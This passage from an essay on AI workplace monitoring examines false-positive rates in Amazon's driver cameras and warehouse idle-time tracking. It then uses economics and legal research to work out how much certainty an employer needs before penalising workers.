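These figures assume that errors are independent and that every driver faces the same risk. Real errors have lasting causes, so they can affect the same drivers repeatedly. If a hedge hides the view at a junction, a careful driver may roll past the stop sign and stop where the road is visible. The camera may then flag everyone who drives that route, every day. A driver who checks the mirrors more often than colleagues may be flagged for distraction on any route.

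Among 1,000 faultless drivers, a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces 200 false flags in four weeks. If these are spread evenly across the drivers, they lead to about one wrongful penalty. If they all fall on 100 drivers whose routes include a blind junction, the average error rate is the same, but those drivers average two flags each and 32 of them receive a penalty.

At an error rate of 0.1%, by contrast, concentrating the errors reduces the total number of penalties. The 2,000 false flags would lead to 323 penalties if they were spread evenly across drivers, but only 100 if the same 100 drivers received all of them. But those 100 drivers would be penalised in almost every four-week period, and would soon lose their jobs if the penalties escalated.

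Three random errors in a row are unlikely, which is the usual argument for waiting until the third flag before penalising a worker. But three flags caused by the same blind junction are one mistake counted three times, so it would be fairer for the operator to count flags with the same place and cause once.

An operator can check for this kind of clustering without knowing which flags are wrong. If errors were independent and all drivers equally exposed, the variance of the number of flags per driver would be about the same as the mean. A much larger variance shows that something differs between drivers or between routes. Having drivers swap routes helps to separate the two. If the flags stay with the route, the junction is the likely cause. If they follow the driver, the cause could be bad driving or a face or habit that the camera misreads, and somebody has to watch the footage to find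 out which.

### What drivers said about Amazon's cameras

Amazon announced in February 2021 that it would fit its delivery vans with AI driver-monitoring cameras from Netradyne. Later that year, more than half of its US fleet had them. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, interviewed six drivers and the owner of a delivery company for *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make* (2021).

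One of the drivers said most false flags in his company concerned stop signs. The camera misidentified yield signs as stop signs, and a few times it reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had no sign. Other drivers complained of distraction flags when they looked in a side mirror before changing lanes. A driver in Los Angeles said he got a camera alert to keep a safe distance whenever another car cut in front of him. According to an Amazon document that Motherboard obtained, the system recorded an event when the gap to the vehicle ahead was 0.6 seconds or less. In his case, the system may have measured the gap correctly but attributed the event to the wrong driver.

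A few interviews can't establish an error rate, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the drivers described errors with fixed causes, which the independence assumption leaves out. Some had adapted by stopping twice at each junction, once for the camera and once to see the road. Others had covered the lens with stickers.

Amazon replied that since it installed the cameras, accidents had fallen by 48%, stop-sign and signal violations by 77%, and distracted driving by 75%. In 2023 it told Royle that the collision rate had fallen by 35%. If the cameras prevented a third of collisions, that is a strong reason to keep them, but it doesn't show whether a particular flag was correct. Better driving also makes each flag less reliable. Suppose a camera raises 100 stop-sign flags a week, ten of them wrong. If real violations then fall by 77% and the camera still raises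 ten wrong flags a week, only about 21 flags are correct, and the false discovery rate rises from 10% to 33%.

Fewer flags are also weak evidence of fewer crashes. In *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing* (2016), the US truck-safety regulator tested a monitor without video in 20 working trucks. Speeding violations fell by 37% in the first two weeks of alerts, then returned almost to their old level as managers stopped coaching drivers. The rate of crashes, near-crashes and similar incidents did not change significantly. However, *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (Camden, Soccolich and colleagues, 2023), a test of three cameras, cites two earlier studies in which in-cab monitoring combined with coaching cut safety-related events by between 37% and 60%.

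FMCSA's trial also shows that a correctly flagged violation may not deserve a penalty. The seatbelt sensor was accurate every time, yet 85% of the violations happened in parking lots and 93% at under 15 miles an hour. The system gave drivers a short time to buckle up before it recorded anything, which is an easy way to keep harmless lapses out of a score.

### What independent tests have measured

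Camden and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute compared cameras from Motive, Samsara and Lytx on a closed track. One driver staged six violations, including phone calls, texting and rolling through a stop sign, 39 times each for every camera. Motive's camera was the most likely to raise an alert for several of them. Motive paid for the study and chose the violations. Samsara's seatbelt alert did not work properly because nobody had enabled it correctly.

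The test measured detection, and the researchers state that they did not assess false alerts in depth. They do report that Lytx had switched off its rolling-stop alert for all customers during the study because of a known problem with false alerts. Stop signs were also the main complaint in the interviews with Amazon drivers, so judging whether a vehicle has stopped properly may be hard for more than one vendor. An operator that cannot fix an unreliable detector should switch it off, at least where its flags affect pay.

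Vendors nevertheless compete on detection. Motive's *AI Dashcam* page now carries a notice that an arbitrator ruled some of its advertising "literally false", including the claim that benchmark tests showed its camera was three to four times as successful as Samsara's. Nauto published a 2024 test by the same institute in which its camera raised an alert for every staged violation, as reported in Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study*. A camera that beeped continuously would also score 100% on staged violations, so a detection rate without a false-positive rate does not justify docking someone's pay.

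A vendor could measure the false-positive rate far more easily than an exam board can. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 innocent events, which 60 drivers produce in one week. Reviewers would need to watch only the flagged clips, because nearly all the other events are innocent. Netradyne says it has more than 30 billion miles of driving data (Lockridge, 2026, *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*). Neither Netradyne nor Amazon appears to have published a false-positive rate for the cameras in Amazon's vans, and a lack of data is very unlikely to be the reason.

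Rosenblum wrote in November 2026 that those cameras were still in use. The software has surely changed since 2021, so the old complaints don't show how often it is wrong today. The disputed categories remain prominent. In Netradyne's own data, distraction and following too closely made up more than 70% of severe alerts during the busiest ten minutes of the day, according to FleetOwner's *Netradyne identifies midday peak in severe driving alerts to improve fleet safety* (2026). That figure doesn't distinguish correct alerts from false ones.

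Netradyne has meanwhile automated more of what happens after an alert. Lockridge describes its new AI agents, which start and carry out follow-up on camera data, including giving drivers recognition and writing reports for managers. If managers see only a weekly summary, they have fewer chances to notice that the same junction keeps producing flags.

### How a false flag travels from Amazon to a driver's pay

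The drivers in Amazon's vans work for small contractors, which Amazon calls delivery service partners. In 2021, Vice reported, Amazon gave every driver a weekly rating and combined the ratings into a scorecard for the contractor. A contractor rated "fantastic" earned a bonus, which one owner put at 15 cents a package. At that rate, a firm delivering 20,000 packages a week would earn a $3,000 bonus.

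To get the top rating, a contractor typically needed five or fewer following-distance events per 100 trips. Twenty vans make that many trips in a five-day week. If the camera judged following distance 100 times on each trip, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would produce five false flags per 100 trips, leaving no allowance for real violations.

Some contractors then applied a stricter rule to their drivers than Amazon applied to them. In a message posted on Reddit, one owner complained of losing thousands of dollars over seatbelt violations and warned that anyone with a single Netradyne event would automatically lose their incentive. Amazon's rule allowed a few events per 100 trips. With 500 scored events a week and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a faultless driver would lose the incentive in 39% of weeks under the owner's rule.

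The Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* reports that Amazon said contractors decide whether to offer such incentives and that base pay never changes. Contractors could in turn attribute a driver's lost money to the scorecard. Both explanations may be true, which leaves the driver with two companies that each hold the other responsible.

Drivers who want an error corrected have to go through their contractor, which appeals to Amazon. Amazon told Vice that its employees manually review every event that a contractor appeals, and the Washington Examiner reports that a successful appeal removes the event from the contractor's scorecard. But four drivers and an owner told Vice that appeals were impossible in most circumstances. The owner thought they were futile because there were so many events to review and so little chance of success.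 A driver in Oklahoma said his company wouldn't take up a dispute without clear evidence.

Contractors' incentives may explain some of this. A contractor gains from an appeal only if removing a single flagged event would change its rating. If the rating is well inside or far outside the limit, an appeal takes staff time and gains the contractor nothing, even when the driver's own bonus depends on the result. An operator can avoid the problem by letting drivers see the clip and appeal directly, and by requiring contractors to repay any money they withheld because of a wrong flag.

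### Idle time in the warehouse

Amazon's warehouses in the United States track "time off task", the minutes a worker spends away from assigned work. In a September 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, which The Verge published the following year, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity without input from supervisors". Between August 2017 and September 2018, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency, roughly 10% of the workforce there, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*.

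KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that Amazon denied software dismissed anyone, said its outside lawyer had made a mistake, and said it was correcting the record with the board. According to KUOW, the letter itself said that managers asked workers about their absences and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. None of the published figures show how often managers stopped one. We can't work out an error rate from the 300 dismissals either, because nobody outside Amazon knows how many of those workers had an explanation that the system missed.

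The outcome when a manager did nothing matters more than whether a manager could intervene. The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don’t See* (2021), an investigation of the company's Staten Island warehouse, found that idle time was treated as the worker's fault by default. Managers had to ask what had happened and enter an excuse, such as a broken machine, by hand. One manager might keep track of 50 to 100 workers on a laptop. Under such a rule, idle time caused by a broken machine can count against the worker whenever a busy manager doesn't ask about it.

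In 2019, after months of praise, Dayana Santos lost her usual assignment because her bus was late. That afternoon a promised new task never came through and another worker had taken her station, so her time off task rose while she walked around the warehouse looking for a free one. Amazon fired her the same day. It later contested her unemployment benefits, but a judge sided with her, noting that she had received no warning and that Amazon had not proved she was off task. One mix-up produced all her idle minutes, so they were not independent errors, but a system that counts minutes treats a long mix-up as strong evidence that the worker was off task.

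According to internal documents, managers were told to address only the "top offender" for time off task in each department on each shift. This limits reprimands, but it selects a person even when nobody has done anything wrong. In a department of 50 equally diligent workers, if luck alone decided who had the most idle time, each would be the top offender about five times in a year of 250 shifts.

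Amazon told The New York Times that fewer than 1% of terminations in 2019 were over productivity or time off task. About 650,000 people left Amazon that year, so if the company counted all departures as terminations, fewer than about 6,500 people lost their jobs for these reasons. If it counted only dismissals, the number would be smaller. Either way, the percentage measures how rare the penalty was among people who left, not how often it was wrong.

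Milder penalties were far more common. *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (Reuters, 2022) cites court papers showing that Amazon issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" (warnings, suspensions and dismissals) at Staten Island in the year to April 2020. The site had about 5,300 employees, so it issued about 2.5 disciplines per job. A warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, issued about 3.6 per job, and one in North Haven, Connecticut, issued about one. This gap within one company suggests that managers' habits affect how many workers are disciplined, though the sites may also differ in their work and turnover.

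Some of the thresholds for discipline left almost no room for monitoring errors. An Amazon worker in New York received a write-up for making four mistakes while picking more than 15,800 items correctly in a week, a mistake rate of 0.025%. If the monitoring system falsely recorded one mistake per 4,000 items, someone who picked that many items perfectly would also be charged with about four mistakes. An employer that disciplines people for one mistake in 4,000 needs records considerably more accurate than that. Amazon told Reuters that this and similar write-ups didn't reflect its current policies, and acknowledged that some managers had disciplined workers they should have coached.

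### What averaging does

In June 2021 Amazon announced that it would average time off task over a longer period. Dave Clark, then head of its consumer business, wrote to employees that this would ensure "more signal and less noise". In the announcement, *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer*, Clark explained that workers stop for many legitimate reasons, such as talking to a manager or a mechanical failure, and that the measure is mainly meant to find faults in the operation. The New York Times reported that workers could no longer be fired over one bad day, and that those who already had been were eligible for rehiring. According to Reuters, Amazon did not specify the new period.

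Averaging reduces the random variation in idle time from shift to shift. Suppose a worker normally has ten idle minutes a shift, but on 2% of shifts a machine breaks down and idle time reaches 60 minutes. If the employer flags every shift above 30 minutes, the worker has a 33% chance of at least one false flag in 20 shifts. If the employer instead flags the worker only when the 20-shift average is above 30 minutes, a false flag would take breakdowns on at least nine of those shifts, which practically never happens.

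The general relation is

variance of the average = P + R/n

where n is the number of shifts, R is the variance of the random part within one worker's shifts and P is the variance of lasting differences between workers. Averaging over 20 shifts divides R by 20 and leaves P untouched. If an old scanner or a distant workstation costs someone 35 minutes every shift, their average is 35 minutes however long the period, and the monitor flags them every time. A longer average therefore protects people from bad luck but makes the system look more certain about those whose working conditions are permanently worse. To protect them too, the employer has to compare workers with others on the same task and equipment.

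Averaging also hides some real violations. A worker who sleeps for three hours on one shift and has ten idle minutes on each of the other 19 averages 18.5 minutes, well below the threshold. That is probably acceptable for a productivity measure but would be absurd for dangerous conduct such as drunk driving, so an operator should average minor lapses and respond separately to serious single events.

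### The French case and the length of memory

An employer must keep data to average over a long period, and Amazon still had to pay €15 million in France mainly because it kept too much. The data protection authority, which inspected two of its warehouses in November 2019, called the monitoring "excessively intrusive", according to Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024). PPC Land reports that the court that heard Amazon's appeal found the fast-scan indicator lawful because Amazon used it to find storage errors, not to set a working speed. The court found the idle-time indicator proportionate because it ignored any pause under ten minutes. It also accepted an indicator that covers scanner activity just before and after breaks.

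The court described the 31-day storage of every indicator as serious negligence. Its reasoning concerned privacy and intrusion, so the judgment doesn't settle how often an indicator may be wrong, but it does affect how an employer can reduce errors. An employer can calculate a monthly average from a running total and a count of shifts, without storing a month of individual flags. But a worker who wants to show that a broken machine caused Tuesday's idle time needs Tuesday's record. A sensible compromise is to show workers each flag within a day or two, record their explanation while they still remember the event, and then delete the detail unless someone disputes it.

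### Limits that workers negotiate

Amazon largely decided these rules alone, though under pressure, and it can withdraw the concessions it makes. In Bessemer, Alabama, workers who campaigned for a union in 2021 objected most to time off task and other productivity monitoring, according to The New York Times. They lost the vote by more than two to one. Amazon changed its time off task policy a few months later, after the newspaper repeatedly asked about it and about Santos. The company said it had been considering the change for months.

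UPS drivers have a union contract, negotiated by the Teamsters, with clauses on cameras and tracking data. When Amazon was fitting its vans with cameras that film the driver, a UPS spokesman told the Washington Examiner that UPS was testing some outward-facing cameras, along with in-cab sensors that had no video or audio capability. Sensors that don't film a driver's face can't misclassify a glance in the mirror as distraction, but they also can't provide footage that clears the driver. In one case Royle describes, the camera system flagged a man for being on the phone when he was scratching his beard. His side disputed the violation, and video can show what his hand was doing. A union could seek both protection from such errors and access to video evidence by allowing in-cab footage only when the driver wants to use it in their own defence.

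Contracts can also require evidence beyond the monitor's own data before a dismissal. In the example of 10,000 shifts, the monitor raised 90 correct flags and 198 wrong ones. Suppose a second source of evidence, such as a supervisor's direct observation, confirms 80% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 72 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones, and the false discovery rate falls from 69% to 22%. The improvement depends on the second source's errors being different from the monitor's. A supervisor who only checks the scanner's report against its own log will confirm every error in it. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) explains that from July 2027, California will require human corroboration when an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.

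Amazon's drivers are to wear smart glasses with cameras, and in September 2026 the company said that surveillance had never been the intent, according to *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026). But that intent does not bind a future manager who wants to know why a delivery was late. A contract that limits the use of recordings from any device in discipline would still apply after the technology changes.

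## Setting the tolerance for each penalty

A contract, company policy or law that limits how an employer may use an AI monitor has to specify how certain the employer must be before it penalises someone. The required certainty depends on how bad it is to penalise an innocent worker and how bad it is to let a real violation go unpunished.

### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged worker really broke the rule. C_fp is the cost of a wrongful penalty, and C_fn is the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that follows when a real violator goes unpenalised. If the employer imposes the penalty, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Penalising is the better choice only if

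p × C_fn ≥ (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a wrongful penalty is as bad as a missed violation, the employer needs to be 50% sure before penalising a worker. If it is 19 times as bad, the employer needs to be 95% sure, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99% sure.

The certainty required for a penalty depends only on the ratio between the harm of penalising a worker wrongly and the harm of letting a violation go. Multiplying both harms by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged. High stakes therefore don't justify a stricter standard by themselves, although Kaplow (2012) notes in *Burden of Proof* that lawyers usually defend the strict standard in criminal trials this way. High stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too. A dismissal should require more certainty because wrongly losing a job is far worse than keeping on a worker who broke a rule, particularly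 when the employer could respond to most violations in a milder way.

The answer also depends on whose costs the employer counts. Suppose that a miss costs $1,000, that replacing a dismissed worker costs the employer $3,000, and that the worker loses $17,000 in wages before finding another job. An employer that counts only its own $3,000 will dismiss people when it is 75% sure. If it counts the full $20,000, it needs to be 95% sure.

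### Borderline flags and average flags

The rule applies to each case separately, so the employer should set its threshold where the least certain case it penalises just meets the required probability. Cases above the threshold are more certain, so the average penalty is right more often than a borderline one.

An employer that looks only at the average certainty of its penalties can easily impose some that fail its own standard. Suppose it requires 95% certainty and suspends 100 workers. If 90 of the suspensions are each 99% likely to be right and the other ten are each only 59% likely, the average is 95%. But the employer should not have imposed any of those ten, and about four of them involve innocent people.

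Averages also hide how few of the flags added by lowering a threshold are correct. In the example of 10,000 shifts, 16% of all flags at the low threshold were correct, but only 2% of those added by moving from the middle threshold to the low one were.

Many monitors produce a score that isn't a probability, so a suspicion score of 60 out of 100 need not mean that the person is 60% likely to be guilty. An employer can estimate how often its borderline flags are correct by reviewing a sample of those that only just passed the threshold. If it can measure only the average accuracy of all its flags, it should require a higher average than the cost ratio suggests.

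### From a required share to a maximum error rate

An employer that can't judge the probability behind each flag can still limit the false-positive rate. Let q be the share of penalties that have to be correct, b the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, with D and F counted after whatever checks the employer makes before it penalises anyone. The share of correct penalties is one minus the false discovery rate, so

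q = bD / [bD + (1 − b)F]

and solving for F gives the highest false-positive rate that is compatible with q:

F = bD(1 − q) / [q(1 − b)]

The table applies this to a base rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90%. The required shares are illustrative. The third column gives the cost ratio at which an employer would demand that much certainty.

| Penalty | Required share correct (q) | One wrongful penalty is as bad as | Highest false-positive rate (F) | Clean cases that would show it |
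|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching message | 50% | 1 miss | 0.9% | 330 |
| Suspension | 95% | 19 misses | 0.05% | 6,300 |
| Dismissal | 99% | 99 misses | 0.009% | 33,000 |

The last column uses the rule of three and assumes that the test produces no false flags.

The example monitor's false-positive rate of 2% is too high even for coaching messages. At its high threshold, the rate falls to 0.3%, but the detection rate also falls, to 60%, which lowers the limits on the false-positive rate. The monitor then meets the limit for coaching messages, but its false-positive rate is still about nine times too high for suspensions.

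The base rate of violations matters just as much. The limit for suspensions drops from 0.05% to 0.005% if one case in a thousand contains a violation, and rises to 0.5% if one in ten does. Employers seldom know the base rate well, and overestimating it makes the limit too lax, so they should use the lowest plausible figure.

Even if two sites both meet the 95% requirement, a worker who never breaks a rule could be 100 times as likely to be wrongly suspended at the site where violations are common as at the site where they are rare. Kaplow criticises this type of target with two extreme cases. If a system deters everyone, the few penalties it still imposes are all mistakes, so its ratio of correct to wrong penalties is zero. If everyone breaks the rules, an employer could punish people at random and never be wrong. A required share of correct penalties therefore can't be the only limit.

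### Why wrongful penalties weaken compliance

A worker who breaks a rule receives a penalty with probability D, and a worker who follows it receives one with probability F. What a worker gains by behaving well is the difference:

incentive to behave = (D − F) × penalty

Suppose the penalty is $100 and the monitor catches 60% of violations without ever flagging an innocent worker. Following the rule saves a worker $60 on average. The employer then lowers the threshold for flagging, so that the monitor catches 70% of violations but also flags 20% of innocent cases. A worker who breaks the rule now expects to lose $70, but one who follows it expects to lose $20, so the incentive to follow the rule falls from $60 to $50 even though the monitor catches more violations.

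In a 1986 model by the economist Ivan Png, penalising one more innocent person in every hundred weakens deterrence as much as letting one more violator in every hundred escape (*Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*). Polinsky and Shavell's *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (1989) extended the study of legal error to litigation.

This gives even an employer that doesn't care about fairness a reason to avoid wrongful penalties, but a weaker one than it seems. In the example of 10,000 shifts, D − F is 92% at the low threshold, 88% at the middle one and about 60% at the high one. Deterrence is therefore strongest at the low threshold, where 84% of the people penalised would be innocent. Kaplow's short companion article, *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), shows that someone who cares only about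 deterrence should keep lowering the threshold until an extra percentage point of detection adds a full point of false positives. Under the 95% rule for suspensions, an extra point of detection may add only about 0.0005 points of false positives.

In a similar comparison of legal systems, *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the standard of proof in common-law countries may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, while the higher standard in civil-law countries makes sense if avoiding errors also matters for its own sake. Employers who want a strict limit on wrongful penalties likewise need a reason other than deterrence.

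Penalties that sometimes fall on innocent people discourage harmless and useful behaviour as well as violations. Kaplow calls this chilling, and includes decisions to fire employees among those that raise the problem. A driver who expects a distraction flag may stop checking the mirrors, and a warehouse worker may not stop to help a colleague. In Kaplow's analysis, the best evidence threshold depends on how many violations and useful acts the penalty discourages, how harmful the violations are, and how valuable the useful acts are. An employer should demand strong evidence if a violation does little harm and people would give up a lot of useful activity to avoid being penalised. Weaker evidence is enough if the violation is extremely dangerous, easy to deter and hard to confuse with anything useful.

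This is also an objection to the cost-ratio rule, which treats the two costs as fixed. Kaplow points out that they depend on people's behaviour, which changes with the threshold. A stricter standard can even increase the number of wrongful penalties, because more people return to the harmless activity that the monitor tends to misread. He concedes that the quantities in his analysis are hard to measure, and few employers could estimate how many mirror checks their cameras prevent. The cost-ratio rule seems a reasonable approximation as long as the employer re-estimates the costs once workers have adapted to the monitor.

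### What happened in the laboratory

In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. Each student started with some money, usually €10, and chose whether to steal €10 from a stranger. The students knew how likely a thief was to be fined €10, and how likely an honest student was to be fined the same amount by mistake.

In the first study, with 48 students, 29.2% stole when every thief was fined and no honest student was. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When every thief was fined but honest students also had a 50% chance of a fine, 86.5% stole. Part of this increase comes from the study's design. The fine equalled the stolen sum, so thieves ended up no better off on average than honest students when there were no errors, and €5 better off when there were. Near the break-even point, a small change in the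 odds will change many people's decisions.

The second study compared the two kinds of error among 144 new students, who each made one choice. Theft was more common when honest students could be fined (91.7%) than when half of the thieves escaped (75%), although the average gain from theft was €5 in both cases. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the gap to risk aversion. An honest student who is wrongly fined is left with nothing, while a thief who escapes goes from €10 to €20, and most people care more about their last €10 than about an extra €10. The gap disappeared when the researchers changed the starting sums to remove this difference, so they found no sign that people especially resent unjust fines. If workers respond in the same way, wrongful deductions will reduce compliance most among those with the least money.

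Teamwork is closer to the experiment in Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014). *Judicial Error and Cooperation* tested 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen, who played in groups of five. Each player received 20 points and could keep them or pay them into a common fund, which returned 0.3 points to every member for each point paid in. The group earned most if everyone contributed, but each player earned most by keeping everything. Players were then fined for every point they kept. A fine of 0.8 points made contributing more profitable than keeping, but a fine of 0.6 points did not. Errors were then added with a probability of 25% or 50%. One kind made a player pay the full fine regardless of their contribution, and the other let a player pay nothing.

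Without errors, the larger fine raised average contributions from 24% of the points to 86%. Errors cut contributions by 23% to 42%, and wrongful fines reduced them about as much as missed free riders did. Contributions also fell in the groups with the smaller fine, where keeping the points was the profitable choice even without errors, so the players weren't responding only to their own expected earnings. In nearly all conditions, players earned less under the error-prone fines than in the first round, which had no fines.

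The error rates in this experiment were at least 500 times the table's limit for suspensions, and the players knew the odds exactly, so the experiment can't show whether a false-positive rate of 0.05% would change anyone's behaviour. It is more relevant to workplaces where small errors have accumulated, as in the example of the camera that led to penalties for a third of faultless drivers every four weeks.

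Some wrongful penalties don't weaken the incentive to work carefully. Rizzolli and Stanca describe an objection by the economist Henrik Lando, who considered cases where the authorities punish the wrong person for a real crime. If a scanner logs a colleague's mistakes under a worker's name, it does so whether or not she makes mistakes of her own, so the penalty, though still unjust, gives her no reason to become careless.

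### How much worse is it to punish the innocent?

The English jurist William Blackstone gave the best-known answer in the 1760s, when he wrote that it is better "that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, whoever punishes has to be at least 91% sure of guilt.

Few monitors could justify a penalty on that basis without other evidence. At its high threshold, the example monitor flags 30 innocent shifts and misses 40 violations. If one wrongful penalty is as bad as ten misses, the total harm equals 340 misses. An employer that penalised nobody would miss all 100 violations but do less than a third as much harm. If a wrongful penalty is only as bad as one miss, the high threshold is worth using because its total harm falls to 70, but the middle threshold's total of 208 is still worse than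 penalising nobody.

*Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) cites several critics of Blackstone's ratio. Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan want the law to also consider the harm done when guilty people go free. Daniel Epps complains that most lawyers treat the principle as self-evident and rarely examine its drawbacks. Jeremy Bentham mocked writers who tried to outdo one another in humanity until they demanded absolute certainty, which would mean nobody could be punished. Kaplow compares the maxim with medicine, where a doctor would ask how dangerous the disease and the operation are before saying that it is better to leave ten sick patients untreated than to operate on one healthy person.

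I find Kaplow's comparison persuasive against using one ratio for every penalty.

 

Ten to one is far too strict for a coaching message and may be too lax for a dismissal.

There is also an economic argument for favouring the innocent, which doesn't assume that a wrongful conviction is worse in itself than a wrongful acquittal. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) start from the fact that punishment costs money, so a wrongful conviction adds an expense that a wrongful acquittal avoids. Dismissals are also expensive, since an employer that fires an innocent worker has to recruit and train a replacement.

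Public opinion doesn't settle the ratio. Garrett and Mitchell surveyed more than 12,000 Americans and found that most considered false convictions and false acquittals equally bad, while a sizeable minority thought false acquittals were worse. But *Experimental Evidence of Type I and Type II Error Tradeoffs* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Stanton Hudja and colleagues had people divide a fixed number of points between preventing the two errors, and most gave priority to preventing wrongful convictions. The results may differ because rating two errors is a different task from dividing a limited number of points between them.

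Another experiment is closer to workplace monitoring. In *Justice before expediency*, Bystranowski and Hannikainen asked people about proxy crimes, where the law bans one kind of conduct as a stand-in for the offence it targets. An idle scanner is a similar proxy, because the employer's concern is whether the worker is working. Support for such bans depended mainly on how many innocent people the bans would catch, and much less on how many guilty people they would miss.

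These differences of opinion affect decisions. In one study that Garrett and Mitchell describe, people saw the same evidence, but those who most wanted to avoid false acquittals convicted in 58% of cases, compared with 25% for those who most wanted to avoid false convictions. An employer that tells its managers to act on "sufficient proof" will probably get similar variation, so it should write the standard down as a number.

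Some people reject the whole calculation because they think no saving can justify punishing an innocent worker. The cost-ratio rule adds up gains and losses across different people, but a worker who is wrongly fired suffers a loss she did not deserve and receives none of the gains. The obvious reply, which comes from Bentham, is that any system that punishes people will sometimes punish the wrong person, so the only way to rule out wrongful penalties is to have no penalties at all.

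That reply works against a demand for zero errors, but not against a more modest version of the view. An employer that makes every reasonable check and still gets a case wrong is in a different position from one that skipped a five-minute phone call to save money. On the modest version, an employer calculating C_fn may count the harm that violations do, but not the money it saves by leaving out a check, which is the most tempting reason to set a high tolerance. This doesn't determine what the tolerance should be.

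### Stopping the van and punishing the driver

The case for a lax threshold is strongest where a miss can kill someone, as when a driver is falling asleep. A wrongful suspension seems a minor harm compared with a death.

The cost-ratio rule supports this argument for an immediate intervention. Suppose one missed episode of drowsiness in a thousand leads to a crash that costs $10 million, so the average miss costs $10,000. Suppose also that a needless stop costs $50 in lost time. The operator should then stop the van whenever the probability of drowsiness is above 0.5%. If drowsiness occurs on one shift in a thousand and the monitor detects 90% of it, the operator could accept false stops on up to 18% of the other shifts. In practice it would want far fewer, because drivers who are stopped needlessly every week will start to ignore the alerts or cover the camera.

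Punishing the driver afterwards is a separate decision with different costs. Once the van has stopped, a suspension can't prevent a crash that night, so its benefit depends on how well it prevents future ones. If that benefit is worth $2,000 and a wrongful suspension costs $38,000, the operator needs to be at least 95% sure before suspending the driver. Kaplow similarly distinguishes regulating future conduct from punishing past acts. He thinks the comparison with medical treatment fits well for regulation, whereas punishment mainly affects how people behave in anticipation of it.

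One objection is that the two decisions are hard to separate, since taking away a driver's work both punishes the past and prevents future harm. Kaplow treats the loss of a licence as a mixed case for this reason. If a driver has an untreated sleep disorder, waiting for 95% certainty leaves a dangerous person on the road. But the operator can give the driver paid non-driving work until a doctor has seen him, which removes most of the danger and does far less harm than a wrongful dismissal.

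Drivers still have a reason to stay sober if suspicion alone leads only to a roadside stop, because the stop lets the operator collect better evidence. The operator can therefore set a low threshold for stops and base punishment on a breath test. Suppose that only 5% of the drivers it stops for suspected drinking have been drinking, and that the test detects 95% of those who have and wrongly implicates one in 1,000 of those who haven't. A driver who fails the test is then 98% likely to have been drinking.

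Separate thresholds for stops and penalties fail if the stop is itself a penalty. A driver who loses an hour's pay, misses a delivery target and gets a mark on his record has been punished at 0.5% certainty, even if the operator doesn't call it a punishment. To prevent this, the operator has to pay for the time, adjust the target and keep unconfirmed stops out of the driver's score.

### Writing the tolerance down

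A monitor can achieve the required share of correct penalties and still cause many wrongful ones. If 1,000 workers each work 250 shifts a year, a monitor that just meets the 0.05% limit for suspensions would cause almost 120 wrongful suspensions a year, or about one for every eight workers, even though 95% of suspensions would be correct. A written tolerance therefore also needs a yearly limit on wrongful penalties. If the employer and the union agree on no more than five wrongful suspensions a year, the false-positive rate has to be below about 0.002%. The stricter of the two limits should apply. A yearly number also makes negotiation easier, because people can picture five colleagues more readily than a rate of 0.002%.

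The workforce as a whole can stay within the limit while one group bears all the errors. If all five wrongful suspensions fall on the same group of 50 night drivers, a tenth of that group has been wrongly suspended. The employer should apply the maximum rate to each group separately, and choose groups by likely causes of error, such as route, shift and equipment, as well as by skin tone, disability and other legally protected characteristics. In a group of 50, one wrongful suspension exceeds the maximum rate but could be due to chance. A sensible rule is to check after the first whether its cause could affect others in the group, and to halt penalties for that group after a second with the same cause.

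Each group's error rate should have a ceiling, but the rates need not be equal. An employer can equalise the rates by making more mistakes about the group that the monitor treats better. Kaplow raises the same problem with requiring wrongful penalties and misses to be equally likely, because a court could then have to punish more innocent people on purpose.

The employer can't tell whether it has reached a limit unless it finds its wrongful penalties, including those that nobody contests. Independent reviewers should examine a random sample of penalties, using evidence other than the monitor's record. They should not report to the managers who imposed the penalties, because those managers have a reason not to confirm errors that count towards the limit.

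The stop rule sets out which audit results oblige the employer to pause penalties, and it has to allow for chance. Suppose the tolerance is 5% wrongful suspensions, and reviewers check 100 suspensions. A lenient rule would require the employer to stop suspending workers if the reviewers found ten or more wrongful cases. If the true rate of wrongful suspensions were exactly 5%, the employer would have to stop only 3% of the time. But if the true rate were 10%, the employer would still have a 45% chance of carrying on.

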